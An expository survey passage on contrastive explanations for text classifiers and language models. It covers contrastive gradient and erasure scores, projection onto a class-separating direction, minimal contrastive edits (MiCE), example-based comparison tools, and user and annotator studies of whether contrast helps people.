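A language model writes by predicting the next word, and for that task every entry in its vocabulary is a class. With tens of thousands of classes, other words would usually fit the sentence nearly as well as the predicted one. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model, continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Explanations of "barking" alone usually give the highest score to the word just before it, "from". This helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The explanation highlights "dog" when the contrast class is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking", since people rarely ask for help to stop something harmless.

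### Scores for one word against another

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing scores by explaining a difference between two outputs. If z_t is the logit of the predicted word, z_f the logit of the contrast word and x_i the vector of input word i, then the first two scores are

$$S_i^{\text{gradient × input}} = \nabla_{x_i}(z_t - z_f)\cdot x_i$$

$$S_i^{\text{erasure}} = \big[z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[z_f(x) - z_f(x_{\neg i})\big]$$

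Here x_{¬i} is the input with word i set to zero. The third score, the gradient norm, adds up the absolute values of the gradient of z_t − z_f. If a word supports both outputs equally, its effects cancel in all three scores, but the third is never negative, so it doesn't show which output a word supports more.

A variant in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, and divides each output's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares before subtracting. Like dividing by totals, this rescaling would give "alarm" a slightly negative score in the alarm classifier.

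Yin and Neubig tested their scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" high. The table shows results for GPT-2. Each figure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked such word, so 1 is a perfect result.

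| What must agree | Random ranking | Gradient × input | Gradient × input, contrastive | Erasure | Erasure, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and noun, in number | 0.741 | 0.497 | 0.860 | 0.728 | 0.951 |
| Determiner and noun | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 |
| Determiner and noun, with an adjective between them | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 |

Without contrast, both methods did worse than a random ranking on the pronouns. Contrast lowered the scores in the second row, where the determiner comes right before the noun. Ordinary gradient × input was nearly always right there because it tends to highlight the preceding word. Across the 12 sentence types, the gain from contrast generally grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word.

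The test assumes that GPT-2 relies on the word that grammar requires. If GPT-2 predicted "themselves" for some other reason, a faithful explanation would score badly.

### Keeping only the direction that separates two classes

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the contrast inside the model. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the hidden representation h of a text by a list of weights w_c for each class c. For two classes a and b, the direction that separates them is u = w_a − w_b, and the method keeps only the part of h that lies along it:

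$$C(h) = \frac{u\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}\,h$$

*CASE* also uses a projection, but it removes one shared direction and keeps the rest. In the alarm classifier, h is the list of word counts (1, 1, 1) for "check", "my" and "alarm", and u is (1, 0, 0). The projection of h onto u is (1, 0, 0), which leaves only "check".

To score a word, Jacovi and colleagues replace it with a mask and measure how much the probability of class a relative to class b falls. For query_alarm against set_alarm, the fall is 0.231 for "check" and 0 for "alarm", the same as when the classifier has only these two classes. The projection doesn't affect these values, because it leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged. The contrast in this score therefore comes only from comparing the two probabilities.

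Their main example is a RoBERTa classifier that assigns short biographies to 27 professions. Masking names and pronouns lowered the relative probability of "paralegal" by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", by 1.2 points against "accountant" and by only 0.02 points against "composer". In the data, 9 percent of the paralegals are men, compared with 62 percent of the attorneys. The two professions share much legal vocabulary, and the classifier partly used gender to distinguish them. A contrastive explanation can thus expose a cue that separates two classes but is a bad reason for a decision.

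### Edits that change the prediction

An explanation can also be a rewritten text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) looks for a small edit to the text that changes the model's prediction to the contrast class. In one example, the question is how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home, based on a letter. The model answers "by train", and the contrast class is "on foot". MiCE changes "meet you at the train station" to "meet you at your home on foot" and "town" to "house", and the model then answers "on foot".

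The method first trains an editor, the language model T5, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. It then masks some of the words with the largest gradients and puts the contrast label in front of the text, and the editor generates 15 ways to fill the gaps. A binary search varies the share of masked words between 0 and 55 percent to find a small share that is still enough to change the prediction. If no resulting text changes the prediction, the search continues from the three most promising texts, for at most three rounds.

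| Task | Predictions changed | Size of the edit, as a share of the text's words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 100 percent | 17.3 percent |
| Newsgroup posts, 6 classes | 99.2 percent | 26.1 percent |
| Reading comprehension | 91.5 percent | 33.1 percent |

MiCE's edits aren't strictly minimal, because part of an edit may be enough to change the prediction. They are also slow to produce, taking about 15 seconds for a film review. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE's edits were similar in size to the human ones but changed only about 30 percent of the words that people had changed. Ross and colleagues don't consider this a fault, since MiCE's edits explain a model, while people had edited the reviews to change what they truly meant.

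MiCE's edits helped reveal that a classifier relied too heavily on numerical ratings in reviews. In one review, MiCE changed the rating from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier labeled the review negative although the text was still full of praise. Across 902 reviews with very small edits, ratings were among the items MiCE removed and inserted far more often than their frequency would suggest.

None of the three tasks has classes as close as query_alarm and set_alarm. With classes that close, MiCE could mask the wrong words first. It ranks words by the gradient of one class's logit, so in the alarm classifier it would mask "alarm" before "check", although only "check" needs to change. The gradient of the logit difference would rank "check" first. Ross and colleagues compared their gradient-based masking only with random masking, which produced larger edits (25.7 percent of the words for film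 reviews).

Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, also search for small edits. They use BERT to keep the text fluent, and add classifiers that recognise attributes of a text, so that an explanation can describe an edit in terms broader than single words. For example, if "check my alarm" becomes "set my alarm", the attribute might be that the text now gives an instruction. They report that their method did better than earlier ones on four datasets, and that participants in a user study favoured its explanations.

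### What an edit shows that a word score can't

Word scores cover only the words in the text, so they can't identify a missing one. Suppose a classifier assigns "seven o'clock alarm" to set_alarm. Scores for the three words don't show what wording would have made it a query. If inserting "is there a" at the start changes the prediction to query_alarm, the edit shows that the original prediction depended on the absence of question wording.

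Word order can also distinguish two intents. A bank might have one intent for moving money onto a card and another for moving it off. "Transfer from my card to my account" and "transfer from my account to my card" contain the same words. The score for "card" can still differ between them, but only the edit shows that swapping the two nouns changes the intent.

An edit can also replace a whole phrase at once. In "when does my alarm go off", "go off" means "ring", but in "turn my alarm off", "off" helps express the opposite. An attribution method has to divide the credit for "go off" between two words, neither of which means "ring" on its own.

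However, an edit shows only one way to change the prediction. If replacing "check" with "set" changes the prediction, the cause could be removing "check", adding "set", or both. Word scores at least rank all the words in the original text.

### Comparing a text with examples of both classes

Example texts can make a label's meaning concrete. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents SemLa, a visual tool that compares a text with the closest text that has the same label and with a text that has a different label. It draws links between related words in the three texts and shows how much each word adds to the similarity between them. For "check my alarm", the examples might be "what alarms do I have" and "set an alarm for six". "Alarm" would link to both, which marks it as shared, and "check" might link mainly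 to the first.

Battogtokh and colleagues used SemLa on a BERT classifier for Banking77. The classifier most often confused getting_spare_card and top_up_by_card_charge. The word "card" was more common in texts it assigned to the top-up intent. In one spare-card query that the classifier had assigned to the top-up intent, SemLa's links between words pointed to "card" as the source of the confusion.

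This example is more direct evidence that shared keywords cause errors than the Banking77 chart of LIME keywords, because the explanation comes from the classifier that made the error. It is still a single case, and a link between two words shows only that BERT represents them similarly, so "card" may not have caused the mistake. A direct check would be to delete "card" and run BERT again.

Six experts in language technology took part in interviews, three in the first round and five in the second. In the second round, they rated the tool 4.8 out of 5 on average for distinguishing similar labels and 5 for helping them understand individual predictions. These ratings are opinions. The study did not compare the tool with another or count errors found, and one of the experts had advised on the design throughout.

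### Contrastive attribution for recent language models

Researchers have also applied this kind of contrast to models newer than GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. They used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers to assign each input token a share of the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct alternative.

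The hard part was finding two tokens to compare. Four language models each proposed the first token at which an answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The alternative had to put the answer back on a correct course when it replaced the wrong token. Tan and colleagues also required a logit difference above 1. Most failures didn't yield such a pair:

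| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8 percent |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0 percent |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7 percent |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6 percent |

About 196 of the 926 failures were suitable. For most of these, except in mathematics, the scores of the input tokens revealed a plausible cause. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the prompt had hardly counted against the comma in this model, though it clearly did in a model with 4 billion parameters. Many failures in mathematics remained unexplained, such as a wrong digit when the model had to raise 1.0175 to the 20th power.

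Two of the researchers judged by hand whether an explanation revealed a cause. Because they knew the error, they could have read a matching cause into the explanation. In a separate, more objective test, masking the highest-scoring input tokens, about two on average, was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token.

The same method could explain a language model's choice when it is prompted with a list of classes and writes the name of one. Choosing the contrast should be easier, because the rival class is on the list. But class names usually consist of several tokens, and the names of close classes often begin alike. Both card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate start with "card", so the first token may not distinguish them. The explanation would have to start at the first token that differs, or compare the probabilities of the complete names. Tan and colleagues didn't test classification,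 and they suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps as future work.

### Do contrastive explanations help people predict a model?

Yin and Neubig also tested their scores on ten graduate students in machine learning, using 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "black" and "green" or "son" and "brother". The students saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and had to guess which one GPT-2 had considered more likely. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, which gave 4,000 answers in total. For each block of 40, the students saw one kind of explanation or none. GPT-2 was right in half the sentences, so always choosing the correct word would have given 50 percent accuracy.

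| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

All figures are percentages. If each of the five conditions had 800 answers, making the explanations contrastive added 13 correct guesses for gradient × input and 12 for erasure. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs, the gain was small, at 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, the usual threshold for significance. Even with the best explanation, the students were wrong about a third of the time.

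According to the table, contrast helped mainly when GPT-2 was wrong. The statistical analysis in the paper's appendix shows the reverse, with a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and a loss of 1.0 when it was wrong. It is therefore unclear from this study whether contrastive explanations make errors easier to anticipate.

Contrastive explanations helped the students in Xie and colleagues' study far more, but those students had to match two heat maps to two known labels, which is easier than working out a model's prediction from highlights.

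### Do people already explain by contrast?

The case for contrastive explanations rests partly on how people ask questions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which explains why he drank at all, but not why he drank water rather than tea. The question "why did Elmo drink the water?" doesn't say which alternative the asker has in mind, so the answer can address the wrong one. Highlighting the word "alarm" to explain a prediction can fail in the same way, and naming the contrast class prevents this.

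*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's own explanations are contrastive. Annotators marked words in 100 biographies of people in five medical professions. One version of the task asked for the words that explained why someone was, say, a nurse, and the other for those that explained why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three annotators marked each biography in each version.

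The annotators marked about eight words for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. In a surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question, leaving out of the contrastive answer a keyword that surgeons share with other medical professions. The instructions may partly explain the shorter answers, because only the contrastive version included a selection round with detailed guidelines.

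Eberle and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people don't necessarily explain by contrast, and that the words they choose don't differ much between the two versions of the task. Agreement between the versions, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for identical choices, 0 for the agreement expected by chance), ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the profession. Annotators who did the same version agreed with each other about as much.

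A real difference could still produce that much agreement. Suppose one annotator marks eight words of a 30-word biography and another marks only the four of those that rule out a rival class. Kappa is then 0.59, even though the second annotator marked half as many words. Annotators who saw the same version agreed about as much, so people also differ for other reasons, which makes the effect of the question harder to detect.

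The models' explanations changed even less. The rank correlation between scores with and without contrast was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. The two kinds of explanation matched the annotators' words about equally well. On two sets of texts with positive or negative sentiment, the correlation was above 0.99, as expected when there is only one alternative.

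These results suggest that ordinary explanations can already contain an implicit contrast. Jacovi and colleagues noticed this too when they examined errors made by a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In most of their examples, the ordinary highlight matched one of the contrastive ones, usually the one contrasting the model's prediction with the correct answer. They show only a few examples, and the task has just three classes.

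The two kinds of explanation should differ most for confusable classes, and one result from Eberle and colleagues is consistent with this. The less certain a model was of its first choice of profession over its second, the less similar its two explanations were. For RoBERTa, the correlation between certainty and similarity was between 0.6 and 0.73. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that a dentist and a psychologist are easy to tell apart, and that datasets with hundreds of similar labels could give different results.

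### Can a sharper explanation mislead?

A contrastive explanation could also make a wrong prediction more convincing. Suppose a classifier assigns "tell me which alarm I set" to set_alarm. An ordinary explanation might highlight "alarm", which a user could dismiss as uninformative. A contrastive one might highlight "set", which looks more specific. A careful user would notice that "set" refers to a past action here, but a hurried one might accept the prediction because it matches the label.

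In Yin and Neubig's study, making the erasure explanations contrastive raised the share that students rated useful by 18 percentage points, but raised the students' accuracy by only 1.5. With contrastive erasure, students were right more often when they found the explanation useful (70.5 percent of the time) than when they didn't (53.7 percent).

The students guessed what GPT-2 would predict but didn't have to decide whether to trust it, so the study doesn't show how contrastive explanations affect trust in wrong predictions. People lost trust in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier once explanations showed that it relied on snow, which is obviously a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. The word "set" is a good reason to choose set_alarm in most requests, so it is harder to spot when relying on it is a mistake.
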